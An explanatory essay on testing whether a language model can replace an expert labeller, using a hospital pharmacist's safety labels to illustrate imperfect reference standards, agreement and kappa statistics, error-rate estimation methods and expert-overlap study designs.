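All three models had higher alphas than the students on all three kinds of evaluation, and did at least as well on whether a sentence was evaluative. The comparison is not quite fair, because the students' alpha covers the expert and both students together, so it also reflects how well the students agreed with each other. If that figure is roughly the average of the three pairs, a typical student's alpha with the expert was about 0.26 for whether a sentence was evaluative, 0.26 for Affect, 0.15 for Judgement and 0.28 for Appreciation.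 The models are still ahead on all four, though only slightly on Appreciation.

The students worked under several disadvantages. None was a native speaker of English, and the study attributes some of their errors to language skills and fatigue. They also could not discuss their disagreements, and the instructions did not say whether to label what a sentence stated or what it implied. A few well-prepared students might have done better than the models. But the students are a realistic example of the help a university researcher can get, and they had a semester of training, which is more than most projects would provide.

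The study also makes the stronger claim (c), that with careful design a model can perform at a level comparable to the senior researcher's. Its data cannot show this, because no second senior researcher labelled the sentences. The comparison with students supports only claim (b).

Even the best result, Llama's 0.47 for Affect, shows only modest agreement, and no model exceeded 0.33 for Judgement. The study concludes that neither the students' labels nor the models' were reliable enough to train a classifier. Yet a model with these results might well have passed the single-expert test, which requires only that it not be much worse than the students. The hospital should therefore also set a minimum standard in advance, such as catching at least 80 per cent of the answers the pharmacist calls unsafe. Its present model catches 60 per cent, so it would fail even if it did better than every trainee.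 If no trainee met the standard either, the hospital would have to improve the instructions or try a better model before giving the 5,000 answers to trainees or a model.

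## What the expert's own mistakes do to the result

The comparisons so far counted the model as wrong whenever it contradicted the pharmacist. But pharmacists make mistakes too. Some are slips, which a second round of labelling can reveal. Others come from a false belief, which the pharmacist will apply every time.

Walter and Irwig (1988) warn in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that assuming a senior clinician always diagnoses correctly biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. They note that the assumption is tempting, at least when the clinician is compared with junior students. The bias can make a model look worse or better than it is, depending on how many of the expert's mistakes it repeats.

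### Agreement between two imperfect labellers

Let *a* be the share of answers that the model labels correctly and *e* the share that the pharmacist labels correctly. With only two labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, their agreement is

*A* = *ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*).

Suppose the model is right on 95 per cent of answers and the pharmacist on 90 per cent. Then *A* is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86, the hospital's result. Swapping the two accuracies also gives 0.86, because the formula treats *a* and *e* the same way, so the agreement rate cannot show which of the two is better.

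The formula can also be written as (2*a* − 1)(2*e* − 1) = 2*A* − 1. For the hospital, the right-hand side is 0.72, and many pairs of *a* and *e* satisfy the equation.

| Pharmacist correct | Model correct |
|---|---|
| 100% | 86% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 92.4% | 92.4% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 86% | 100% |

Anyone who reports the 86 per cent as the model's accuracy has chosen the top row.

This is the same equation used earlier to estimate how often the model matched the pharmacist's settled view. Here, a label also counts as a mistake if it matches a settled view that is wrong.

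### When the mistakes overlap

The formula assumes that the two make mistakes independently. Without that assumption, the model is right in two situations: it agrees with the pharmacist and the pharmacist is right, or it disagrees and the pharmacist is wrong. So

model's accuracy = agreement − (pharmacist's mistakes that the model repeats) + (pharmacist's mistakes that the model gets right).

Suppose the pharmacist is wrong on 10 of the 100 answers. The hospital knows that the model and the pharmacist disagree on 14 answers, but not how many of the pharmacist's 10 mistakes are among those 14.

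| Pharmacist's mistakes that the model repeats | Pharmacist's mistakes that the model gets right | Mistakes only the model makes | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 96% |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 86% |
| 10 | 0 | 14 | 76% |

All three rows have 14 disagreements. In general, the model's accuracy lies between *A* + *e* − 1 and 1 − |*A* − *e*|, which is 0.76 to 0.96 for the hospital. If the hospital assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the expert's, it gets 0.95, which is close to the most favorable estimate possible.

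The range for unsafe answers is wider. If all eight of the model's apparent misses were false alarms by the pharmacist, the model may have caught every unsafe answer. If ten of the twelve answers that both marked unsafe were in fact safe, the model caught only two of the ten unsafe answers. Its sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent, although the pharmacist is right on 90 per cent of answers in both cases.

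*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible limits on a medical test's sensitivity and specificity when the reference test has known error rates. In one example, the reference test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, and half of its results are positive. The new test agrees with 90 per cent of the reference test's positive results and 90 per cent of its negative results. The new test's sensitivity and specificity could each be anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent.

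The limits narrow if the new test has a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that it repeats at least half of the reference's mistakes. In the example, the upper limit falls from 100 to 90 per cent. If the hospital's model has this tendency, its accuracy cannot exceed its rate of agreement with the pharmacist. With a pharmacist who is wrong on 10 per cent of answers, the model's accuracy is between 76 and 86 per cent.

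Rapid Covid-19 tests show how much more accurate a labeller can look when it shares its reference's mistakes. Studies of these tests used a PCR test as the reference. PCR can miss an infected person when the swab picks up no virus, and a rapid test on a swab from the same place will probably miss that person too. In the final results of one manufacturer's study, the rapid test missed 15.4 per cent of the people who tested positive by PCR. Obradović estimates that it missed between 20 and 23.9 per cent of all infected people, assuming that PCR catches 90 per cent of infections and gives no false positives.

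### How a better model loses marks

When a model is compared with an expert, its correct answers are marked wrong wherever the expert made a mistake. If a pharmacist is right on 90 per cent of questions, even a perfect model would score 90 per cent against the pharmacist's answers. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, warned that studies overstate the errors of computer diagnosis when they take a physician's diagnosis as correct.

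As with the pharmacist's slips, labelling errors lower the measured score most when the label is rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated the evaluation of a medical imaging model against imperfect labels in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. Their labels came from a simulated language model reading radiology reports, but the arithmetic is the same for a human expert. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 had a disease. The labeller identified all of them but also labelled 900 of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill. A perfect imaging model would therefore have a measured sensitivity of only about 53 per cent (1,000 out of 1,900).

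Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated how the model's measured accuracy changes when its mistakes overlap with those in the labels as much or as little as possible. In one case, 30 per cent of patients were ill, the labels had a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, and the imaging model's true sensitivity and specificity were both 80 per cent. Its measured sensitivity could range from 62 to 82 per cent, and its measured specificity from 74 to 95 per cent. Errors in the labels could therefore make the model's specificity look up to 15 percentage points higher than it was.

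Because the comparison underrates some models and overrates others, it can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose again that the pharmacist is wrong on 10 of 100 answers. One model gets all 10 right and makes two mistakes elsewhere, so it agrees with the pharmacist on 88 answers and is correct on 98. A second model repeats eight of the pharmacist's mistakes and also makes two elsewhere, so it agrees with the pharmacist on 96 answers but is correct on only 90. A hospital that chose by agreement would take the second model and get 10 wrong labels instead of two.

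Prompt development can lead a model to repeat the pharmacist's mistakes, because any false belief in the pharmacist's critiques also goes into the prompt and raises the model's agreement with the pharmacist.

### Five unknowns and three numbers

Labelling more answers does not solve the problem, because the hospital has to estimate five numbers from a table that provides only three. The five are the share of answers that are truly unsafe, and the sensitivity and specificity of both the pharmacist and the model. The table has four cells, one for each combination of the pharmacist's label and the model's, but the fourth count follows from the other three and the total.

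At least three different explanations fit the hospital's table exactly, even if we assume that the two labellers' mistakes are independent.

| | Truly unsafe | Pharmacist's sensitivity and specificity | Model's sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist always right | 20% | 100% and 100% | 60% and 92.5% |
| Model always right | 18% | 67% and 90% | 100% and 100% |
| Both make mistakes | 15% | 88% and 92% | 88% and 94% |

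If the pharmacist labelled 100,000 answers and the proportions stayed the same, the hospital would know the three free numbers almost perfectly, but all three explanations would still fit. Statisticians call these error rates unidentifiable, meaning no amount of this kind of data would determine them. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) makes the same point about labels for machine learning. One annotator is generally not enough to determine the error rates, and neither are two without further information.

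A finer scale makes the shortage worse. Walter and Irwig count the unknowns for scales with more than two points. If the pharmacist and the model graded danger from 0 to 3, their table would have 15 free numbers, but a full explanation would have 27 unknowns, because each labeller can confuse any grade with any other.

By the same count, three labellers are enough, again provided that their mistakes are independent, because they produce seven free numbers for the seven unknowns. The third labeller therefore must not tend to make the same mistakes as either of the others. In an example from Walter and Irwig, three readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The calculation gave the second reader the highest error rates, but the data were also consistent with the first and third readers making the same mistakes. If the hospital used a second language model as its third labeller,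 the two models could share mistakes, and the calculation could wrongly attribute errors to the pharmacist.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, found that two frontier models from different companies agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, while people agreed with each other at only 0.17. Every model agreed with the expert slightly more than people agreed with each other. The study concludes that no judge can be validated against such unreliable labels, and proposes that a future version first establish that people agree with one another.

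### Using two groups of answers

Hui and Walter showed how to estimate both labellers' error rates without a third labeller, using two populations in which the condition is not equally common. Each population gives a table with three free numbers, six in total. If each labeller has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two shares of positive items.

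Suppose the hospital draws 100 answers about ordinary medicines and 100 about medicines on its high-risk list, and the pharmacist and the model each label all 200.

| | Ordinary medicines | High-risk medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark unsafe | 9 | 43 |
| Only the pharmacist marks unsafe | 9 | 7 |
| Only the model marks unsafe | 5 | 7 |
| Both mark safe | 77 | 43 |

Agreement is 86 per cent in both groups, but the tables show that the groups differ. If the pharmacist were always right, the model would have caught 9 of 18 unsafe answers about ordinary medicines (50 per cent) and 43 of 50 about high-risk ones (86 per cent). If the model were always right, the pharmacist would have caught 64 per cent for ordinary medicines and 86 per cent for high-risk ones. Both cases contradict the assumption that sensitivity is the same in the two groups.

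To see which labeller is better, compare how much their behaviour changes between the groups. The pharmacist marks 18 per cent of answers unsafe in one group and 50 per cent in the other, a rise of 32 points. The model's share rises by 36 points, from 14 to 50 per cent. The true rise in danger is the same for both, so the model must separate safe from unsafe answers more sharply. In symbols, each labeller's rise equals

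(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (difference in the true share of unsafe answers).

The remaining equations come from comparing how often the pharmacist and the model both mark the same answer unsafe in each group with how often they would do so by chance. Solving all the equations gives a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent for the pharmacist and 95 per cent for the model, and puts the share of truly unsafe answers at 10 per cent in one group and 50 per cent in the other.

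The data also fit a solution in which the safe and unsafe answers are swapped and the pharmacist is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The hospital can rule this out by assuming that its pharmacist does better than chance.

In small samples, a few judgements can change the estimates substantially. If the model had disagreed with the pharmacist on three of the 43 high-risk answers that both marked unsafe, its estimated sensitivity would be 87 per cent instead of 95.

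The assumption of constant error rates may fail too. A pharmacist probably reads an answer about a notoriously dangerous medicine more carefully than one about hay fever tablets. Walter and Irwig give the example of breast screening, where error rates may depend on age because breast tissue changes. Hanada and Futami use a model's own scores to form the two groups, so they need no outside information about the items. But their method still assumes that annotators are just as likely to mislabel high-scoring items as low-scoring ones, and the low-scoring items may well be the ones that people also find difficult.

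Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The two populations were 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at a sanatorium in Missouri. The table compares the Tine test's apparent performance, taking Mantoux as correct, with the method's estimates.

| Tine test | School district, Mantoux taken as correct | Sanatorium, Mantoux taken as correct | Hui and Walter's estimate |
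|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 78% | 97% | 97% |
| Specificity | 98% | 91% | 98% |

If Mantoux is taken as correct, the Tine test looks poor at finding tuberculosis where the disease is rare and prone to false alarms where it is common. By the method's estimates, about 31 of the 37 apparent false alarms at the sanatorium were real cases that Mantoux had missed.

Bacterial cultures gave some independent support for these estimates. Among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the Mantoux test missed 3.0 per cent and the Tine test missed 3.3 per cent. Hui and Walter had estimated 3.4 and 3.1 per cent respectively. This comparison did not test the estimated false-alarm rates.

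### A model that learned from the same textbooks

Hui and Walter's method also requires the pharmacist and the model to make independent mistakes. This means that once we know whether an answer is truly safe, knowing the pharmacist's label doesn't help us predict the model's. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But Obradović cites an argument by Vacek that the two skin tests in their own example may share mistakes, because both depend on the body's reaction to tuberculin. The close match with the cultures suggests that shared misses were not a serious problem there, but shared false alarms remain possible.

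A pharmacist and a language model are more likely to make the same mistakes than an X-ray and a blood test are. The model has probably learned from many of the textbooks, guidelines and interaction tables that pharmacists study, so both may repeat the same errors. Both also read the same answer, so a misleading sentence can fool both. Some answers are also harder to judge than others. Walter and Irwig note that mistakes cluster on borderline patients, and that clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients in the same way.

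Suppose the pharmacist and the model both rely on one textbook, which is right on 95 per cent of answers. The pharmacist's label matches the textbook 90 per cent of the time, the model's matches it 95 per cent of the time, and their slips are independent. They still agree on 86 per cent of answers, but the pharmacist's true accuracy is now 86 per cent (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05) and the model's is 90.5 per cent.

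In this situation, the tables for ordinary and high-risk medicines could be identical to those above. Hui and Walter's method would again estimate accuracies of 90 and 95 per cent, but these would describe how closely each labeller follows the textbook. The method finds the hidden category that best explains why the two labels are correlated, and it cannot tell whether that category is "unsafe" or "unsafe according to the textbook".

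Knowing the pharmacist's true accuracy would not help if the hospital still assumed that the model's errors were independent of the pharmacist's. With *A* and *e* both at 0.86, the agreement formula gives *a* = 1, so the hospital would conclude that the model was perfect, although it was wrong on nearly one answer in ten.

This example makes the errors look smaller than they are, which is typical. Walter and Irwig report an analysis by Vacek showing that when two tests share mistakes, Hui and Walter's method generally underestimates the error rates and can either overestimate or underestimate the share of people with the disease. Statisticians cannot detect this problem from a table of two labellers' answers. With four or more labellers, they can test whether the data fit the assumption of independent mistakes, but the test often misses violations.

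Medical researchers can sometimes reduce the risk by choosing tests that measure different things. *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis*, a study of a parasitic disease in Cameroon, combined microscopy of urine, a genetic test on a genital swab and a visual examination. The hospital's nearest equivalent would be evidence that does not come from reading the answer, such as a record of harm to patients who took the combination.

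### Adding prior knowledge of the expert

When the data fit several explanations, outside knowledge can make some more plausible than others. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995) describe how to include that knowledge in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*. A researcher first expresses what is known about each error rate as a prior distribution, which gives more weight to more plausible values. The researcher then combines the priors with the data to calculate a posterior distribution, an updated range of plausible values for every unknown.

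Joseph and colleagues use the example of a survey that tested 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. A stool examination found the worm in 25 per cent of them, while a blood test was positive in 77 per cent. Joseph and colleagues set 95 per cent ranges for the error rates of both tests, based on published research and specialists' opinions, and used a flat prior for the share infected.

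| | Prior 95% range | Posterior median | Posterior 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stool examination: sensitivity | 5–45% | 31% | 22–44% |
| Stool examination: specificity | 90–100% | 96% | 91–99% |
| Blood test: sensitivity | 65–95% | 89% | 80–95% |
| Blood test: specificity | 35–100% | 67% | 36–95% |
| Share infected | No prior information | 76% | 52–91% |

The data narrowed the range for the blood test's sensitivity but barely changed the range for its specificity, because few of the refugees were free of the worm. Where the data provide little information, the posterior stays close to the prior, so the result depends on who supplied the prior. When the researchers widened every prior range by 10 percentage points, the range for the share infected became 41 to 91 per cent.

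False certainty is more dangerous than a vague prior. From the blood test's results alone, the researchers estimated that the share infected was between 23 and 99 per cent. If they had treated the test's sensitivity as exactly 80 per cent and its specificity as exactly 70 per cent, the range would have narrowed to between 78 and 99 per cent. Assuming that the pharmacist never makes mistakes is an extreme case of the same error.

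The hospital could express its opinion of the pharmacist as an imaginary test. Suppose it is about as confident as if it had seen the pharmacist label 50 answers of known safety and get 45 right. That puts *e* at roughly 80 to 97 per cent. Rearranging the agreement formula gives

*a* = (*A* + *e* − 1) / (2*e* − 1).

With *A* at 0.86, the model is 88 per cent accurate if *e* is 0.97 and 100 per cent accurate if *e* is 0.86. Lower values of *e* would require the model to be more than 100 per cent accurate, so the data are evidence against them. If the mistakes are independent, the model's accuracy is therefore between 88 and 100 per cent, before allowing for the small sample. A full Bayesian calculation would weight the values in this range, mostly by how accurate the hospital believes its pharmacist to be.

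That opinion needs a basis. Obradović acknowledges that the problem seems circular, because measuring the accuracy of a reference test requires another reference test, which needs its own. Evidence of a different kind, such as autopsies or patients' responses to treatment, can break the circle. The hospital could use answers about combinations whose effects are thoroughly documented. But if it has 50 such answers, it can also test the model on them directly, which is simpler than correcting for the pharmacist's mistakes. In both uses, the well-documented combinations are probably the easy ones, so accuracy on them will overstate accuracy on the other 5,000 answers.

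When the hospital has such weak information about the pharmacist, it should report the model's accuracy under several assumed error rates for the pharmacist. If the pharmacist is wrong on 5 per cent of answers, the model's accuracy is between 81 and 91 per cent, however much their mistakes overlap. The range is 76 to 96 per cent if the pharmacist is wrong on 10 per cent of answers, and 71 to 99 per cent if the pharmacist is wrong on 15 per cent.

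### When the expert decides what is right

All of this assumes that the correct label exists independently of the expert. Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint a single domain expert, their "benevolent dictator", whose judgment sets the standard. In their examples, the expert is a psychologist for a mental health chatbot and a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents.

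On this view, the expert's settled judgment is correct by definition, so the only claim to test is (a), that the model reproduces this expert's labels. The expert can be wrong only by being inconsistent, so self-agreement measures everything that can be wrong with the labels. The counting problem also disappears, because the labels are correct apart from occasional slips.

There are good practical arguments for relying on one expert. A single decision-maker avoids conflicts between annotators and the paralysis of trying to satisfy everybody. *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, a page from the same guide, adds that an internal expert knows things about the users and the product that no written instructions fully capture. A second expert from outside might disagree often, mostly because they don't know those things. Paying more people to rate each item also leaves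 less money for rating other items, a tradeoff that Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* describes as a choice between breadth and depth.

In *AI Evals*, a later edition of their guide, Husain and Shankar say that large organisations, or those working across several cultures, may need multiple annotators. They describe their recommendations as opinions about "what works in most cases".

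To decide whether the advice applies, the hospital can ask whether the expert's decision alone makes a label correct. Suppose the label records whether an answer follows the hospital's house style, which requires short sentences and "medicine" instead of "drug". If the pharmacist is in charge of the style, any answer the pharmacist approves follows it. Another pharmacist's preference for "drug" would not show that the label is wrong.

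Product policy works the same way. The hospital may want its AI system to refer every question about pregnancy to a midwife, or only the difficult ones. Someone has to choose, and a label is then wrong only if it contradicts that choice. A poor choice may lead to complaints from patients and a new policy, but it doesn't make the old labels inaccurate.

In drug safety, by contrast, a pharmacist who marks a combination of two medicines safe is wrong if it causes dangerous bleeding, no matter how consistent they are or how much authority they have. A model that reproduces the label repeats the mistake on every similar answer among the 5,000. The hospital may still need to give one person the final say, since a label has to be either safe or unsafe.

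In the guide's own examples, the expert can settle some questions but not others. A lawyer can decide which contract clauses a tool should point out to a client, but a court decides whether a clause is enforceable. A psychologist can decide what tone a chatbot should take, but not whether a reply makes a user more likely to come to harm.

Many labels combine a fact with a decision. "Safe with monitoring," for example, combines a fact about what the medicines do with a decision about whether to rely on monitoring when the patient is at home. The hospital could ask the pharmacist separately whether the combination carries a serious risk without monitoring and whether the answer meets the hospital's rule for patients at home. The pharmacist's judgment can settle the second question if he or she has authority over the rule and applies it consistently, but the hospital needs independent evidence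 to settle the first.

*AI Evals* offers some support for separating the facts in this way. It recommends that an AI system that writes medical reports first show doctors the individual facts, with links to the patient's records, so that they can correct errors before the system writes the report. A pharmacist who checks each claim against a source can still misread the source, and the source can be wrong. But someone else can follow the link and find the mistake, which a bare label of "safe" does not allow.

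## Adding a second expert for part of the sample

The hospital still has no evidence for claim (c), that the model could replace a second pharmacist, because it does not know how often two pharmacists would agree. To find out, it can ask a pharmacist from another hospital to label 50 of the 100 test answers. This would take two and a half hours if each answer takes three minutes to read and label.

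Suppose the second pharmacist does this for 50 answers drawn at random. The first pharmacist marked 10 of them unsafe, and the model agrees with the first pharmacist as often as before.

| | Same label (of 50) | Agreement | Kappa | Both mark unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second pharmacist | 44 | 88% | 0.63 | 7 |
| First pharmacist and model | 43 | 86% | 0.55 | 6 |
| Second pharmacist and model | 43 | 86% | 0.55 | 6 |

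The model's sensitivity was only 60 per cent, but a fully qualified colleague also passed three of the ten answers that the first pharmacist would have stopped. Much of the model's shortfall may therefore be due to the task rather than the model.

The 88 per cent is a standard for replacing a pharmacist, but a model could score higher. If the two pharmacists are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, each must be right on about 94 per cent of answers to agree on 88 per cent. A flawless model would then agree with either of them 94 per cent of the time. If the hospital's model also makes mistakes independently, the three agreement rates imply that it is right on about 91 per cent of answers. These estimates are too high if all three rely on the same faulty textbook.

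### Setting up the overlap

The second pharmacist should review a random part of the test sample. The two pharmacists' agreement rate across the sample cannot be estimated from only the 14 answers on which the first pharmacist and the model disagree.

The second pharmacist must not see the first pharmacist's labels or the model's. The two pharmacists should not discuss any test answer until both have finished, and the hospital should calculate agreement from the labels they gave before talking. The second pharmacist, like the trainees, needs the same instructions, critiques and practice answers as the model.

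It helps to choose a second pharmacist who did not train with the first. Two people from the same department may share local habits, which would raise their agreement and hold the model to a standard that even an outside pharmacist could not meet.

A random 50 of the 100 answers would include only about ten that the first pharmacist marked unsafe. The hospital could instead give the second pharmacist all 20 answers marked unsafe and 30 of the other 80, shuffled together, and weight the results to match the proportions in the full sample. If the second pharmacist confirms 70 per cent of the unsafe labels, the interval around that figure is 48 to 86 per cent with 20 such answers and 40 to 89 per cent with ten. However, a pharmacist who sees so many unsafe answers may start to expect them.

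Finally, the hospital should recalculate the model's agreement on the same 50 answers. If the model's figure is based on all 100 answers and the pharmacists' on only 50, the gap between the two figures could be partly due to the different samples.

### What 50 or 100 answers can settle

The second pharmacist matched the first on one more answer than the model did, with four answers that only the second pharmacist matched and three that only the model matched. That is a lead of 2 percentage points for the second pharmacist, with a 95 per cent interval from 9 points behind the model to 13 points ahead. The comparison is the same as the earlier one between the trainees and the model, with a pharmacist in the trainee's place.

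Kappa is even less precise. The hospital can bootstrap an interval for the difference between two kappas, keeping the three labels for each answer together. The approximate results below assume that the proportions stay the same as the sample grows.

| Answers with three labels | Difference in agreement | 95% interval | Difference in kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 points | −9 to 13 | 0.08 | −0.25 to 0.41 |
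| 100 | 2 points | −5 to 9 | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.31 |

Fifty answers are too few to rule out that the model is much worse than a second pharmacist, or clearly better. So a paper that reports two similar kappas from a sample of this size has not shown that the model is as good as an expert, because a real difference can easily go undetected in a small sample.

The hospital can reuse the sample-size formula from the comparison with trainees to show that the model is at most a given amount worse than the second pharmacist. On 14 per cent of answers, either the model or the second pharmacist matches the first pharmacist, but not both. If the model and the second pharmacist are really equally good, the hospital would need about 90 answers labelled by both pharmacists to rule out a ten-point loss and about 350 to rule out a five-point loss. A few hours of a second expert's time is enough to reveal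 that the model is far below the expert standard, or that the expert standard is itself low, but not to detect a small difference between the model and the second pharmacist.

### Human benchmarks in practice

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* used nearly this design to study how models respond when users dispute their answers. Llama 3.3 70B did most of the labelling. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's.

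| Question about the response | Kappa, model and first expert (320 responses) | Kappa, two experts (100 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it maintain, soften, drop or replace the original claim? | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Whose authority does it rest on? | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Does it validate or resist the user? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| What kind of support does it offer? | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Does it apologise? | 0.94 | 0.91 |

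Comparison with the second expert suggests that the 0.52 in the first row, which would otherwise look like a failure of the model, reflects a hard question, and the researchers interpret it that way. When they merged the four outcomes into two, keeping the claim or giving it up, both kappas rose to 0.67. The experts and the model evidently had much more trouble with degrees of revision than with this basic distinction.

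The tie in the first row is less certain than it looks, though. On samples of this size, the difference between the two kappas is uncertain by about 0.16 in either direction. The kappas also come from different sets of responses, and the 100 shared responses must have been harder for the model than the rest, perhaps because the researchers stratified that subset and so included more of the rare outcomes. The two experts agreed on 69 of the 100, and the model matched them on only 31 of those (44.9 per cent). Even if it sided with the first expert on all 31 responses that divided the experts, it agreed with that expert on only 62 of the 100, compared with 71 per cent of all 320. On the shared responses, then, the second expert matched the first more often than the model did.

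In the second row, the model agreed with the first expert much more often than the second expert did. The two samples may again differ, or the model may have picked up a reading of the instructions that the first expert held and the second did not. Comparing the model with each expert separately helps to distinguish these explanations. The hospital's model matches each pharmacist on 43 answers, so it shows no sign of favouring the first. If it matched the first on 43 and the second on 39, the hospital might suspect that the model had learned the first pharmacist's habits from the critiques in the prompt.

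An expert benchmark is more persuasive when it covers many questions. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own rating questions, 21 in all. Three communication experts rated all the conversations, for a total of 1,050 ratings per expert, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the same conversations.

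Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and the model. Each kappa is based on only about 50 conversations, so any single comparison is imprecise. But the model tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for crowd-workers. The experts agreed closely on whether a supporter had given practical advice (0.77) or explored the other person's experiences (0.76), both of which are visible in the text. They agreed poorly on whether a response conveyed an understanding of those experiences (0.29). A single expert's labels would have looked equally confident on all three questions.

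However, comparing 0.58 with 0.60 makes the model look better than it should. Kumar and colleagues compared experts with one another individually, but compared the model with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than one expert's ratings. If the experts' errors are independent, a fourth expert of the same standard should score about 0.66 against that median. So the model was probably a little worse than an expert, which is still impressive for a model from early 2025.

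Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found a gap between models and researchers too wide for such adjustments to remove. Their benchmark has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the task is to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. All the other frontier models in the study scored within two standard deviations of chance.

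Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience supplied the labels. They read 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, grouped in threes, and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both after the discussion. That researcher's preference became the reference label. Each of the benchmark's 92 labels is therefore one expert's opinion, as in the hospital, and a single researcher supplied 38 of them.

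For the human figure, Baig and colleagues used scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person behind the label, because people who have just persuaded each other would agree too often. But in 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals came from different groups, and often no single outsider had scored both. The 77 per cent figure is therefore based partly on comparing one outsider's score for the first proposal with another outsider's score for the second. Baig and colleagues think this makes the figure slightly too low, since people use a five-point scale differently. They also had to drop some pairs to stop a few proposals from dominating, and other ways of choosing which to drop gave human figures from 70 to 82 per cent.

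Even so, the gap between people and the model is probably real. If the two rates were independent, the interval around the 17-point difference would run from about 4 to 31 points. It should be somewhat wider because the same proposals recur in several pairs.

The 77 per cent is the rate of agreement on clear cases. Before discussion and without any filter, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance, and such labels could not have shown whether one judge was better than another. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68 per cent, and requiring a minimum gap in scores raised it further. Filtering suits a benchmark that compares models, but the hospital should not filter its test answers this way, because its model will also have to label the unclear ones.

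The researchers also had only ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Recordings of the discussions partly support this, since Baig and colleagues traced 17 per cent of disagreements to somebody misreading a proposal. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about how a technique would work, which more time might not have resolved. A human benchmark depends on the conditions of the study, and experts with more time might set a higher one.

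### A third expert on the same answers

If a third pharmacist labels the same answers, the hospital can run the ordinary alternative annotator test, which compares the model with each pharmacist in turn. In *LEXam*, the benchmark of law exams, 50 answers were enough for the ensemble of models to pass with ε set to zero. If the ensemble and the expert had been equally good, even the ensemble's narrowest lead, 34 answers to 16, would have had a probability of only about 0.004.

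The hospital's 50 answers will probably be less decisive, because safe-or-unsafe labels usually tie, while exam grades on a fine scale seldom do. When the two remaining pharmacists disagree, the model and the omitted pharmacist each match exactly one of them, so they always tie. When the two agree, the model and the omitted pharmacist mostly give the same label, which is also a tie. If the pharmacists are right on 94 per cent of answers and the model on 91 per cent, only about six answers in 50 would favour either side. The model would probably win at an ε of 0.2, the value that Calderon and colleagues recommend for experts, but probably not at 0.1.

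### Three labels per answer from changing people

Few hospitals can get three pharmacists to all label the same set of answers. A rota in which each answer gets three labels from whoever is on duty is more realistic. The ordinary test cannot handle such data because no single person has labelled every answer. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for this case. It replaces one human label on each answer with the model's and checks whether the panel's agreement falls.

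1. From the *N* labelled items, draw *N* at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each drawn item, pick *k* of its human labels, normally three.
3. Make a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one of the *k*, chosen at random.
4. Calculate the agreement of the all-human panels, *R*ₕ, and of the mixed panels, *R*ₘ. Omar and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha.
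5. Calculate *R*ₘ − *R*ₕ + ε, where ε = *c* × (*k*꜀/*k*) × (1 − *R*ₕ).
6. Repeat a few hundred times. The model passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

Omar and colleagues set the default value of *c* to 0.1 for panels of three, so *k*꜀ is 3. With three labels per item, the margin is therefore a tenth of the human disagreement. The mixed panels' alpha is allowed to fall to 0.56 if the pharmacists' alpha is 0.60, or to 0.89 if it is 0.90. Replacing one member has less effect in a larger panel, so the factor *k*꜀/*k* shrinks the margin as panel size grows.

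A panel of three contains three pairs of labellers, and the model is in two of them. If the proportions of safe and unsafe labels hardly change, letting the panel's disagreement rise by 10 per cent therefore lets the model disagree with a person 15 per cent more often than two people disagree with each other. For pharmacists who disagree on 12 per cent of answers, that limit is 13.8 per cent. The hospital's model disagrees with them on 14 per cent, just over the limit. A model right at the limit will nearly always fail, because passing the test requires evidence that the model is within it.

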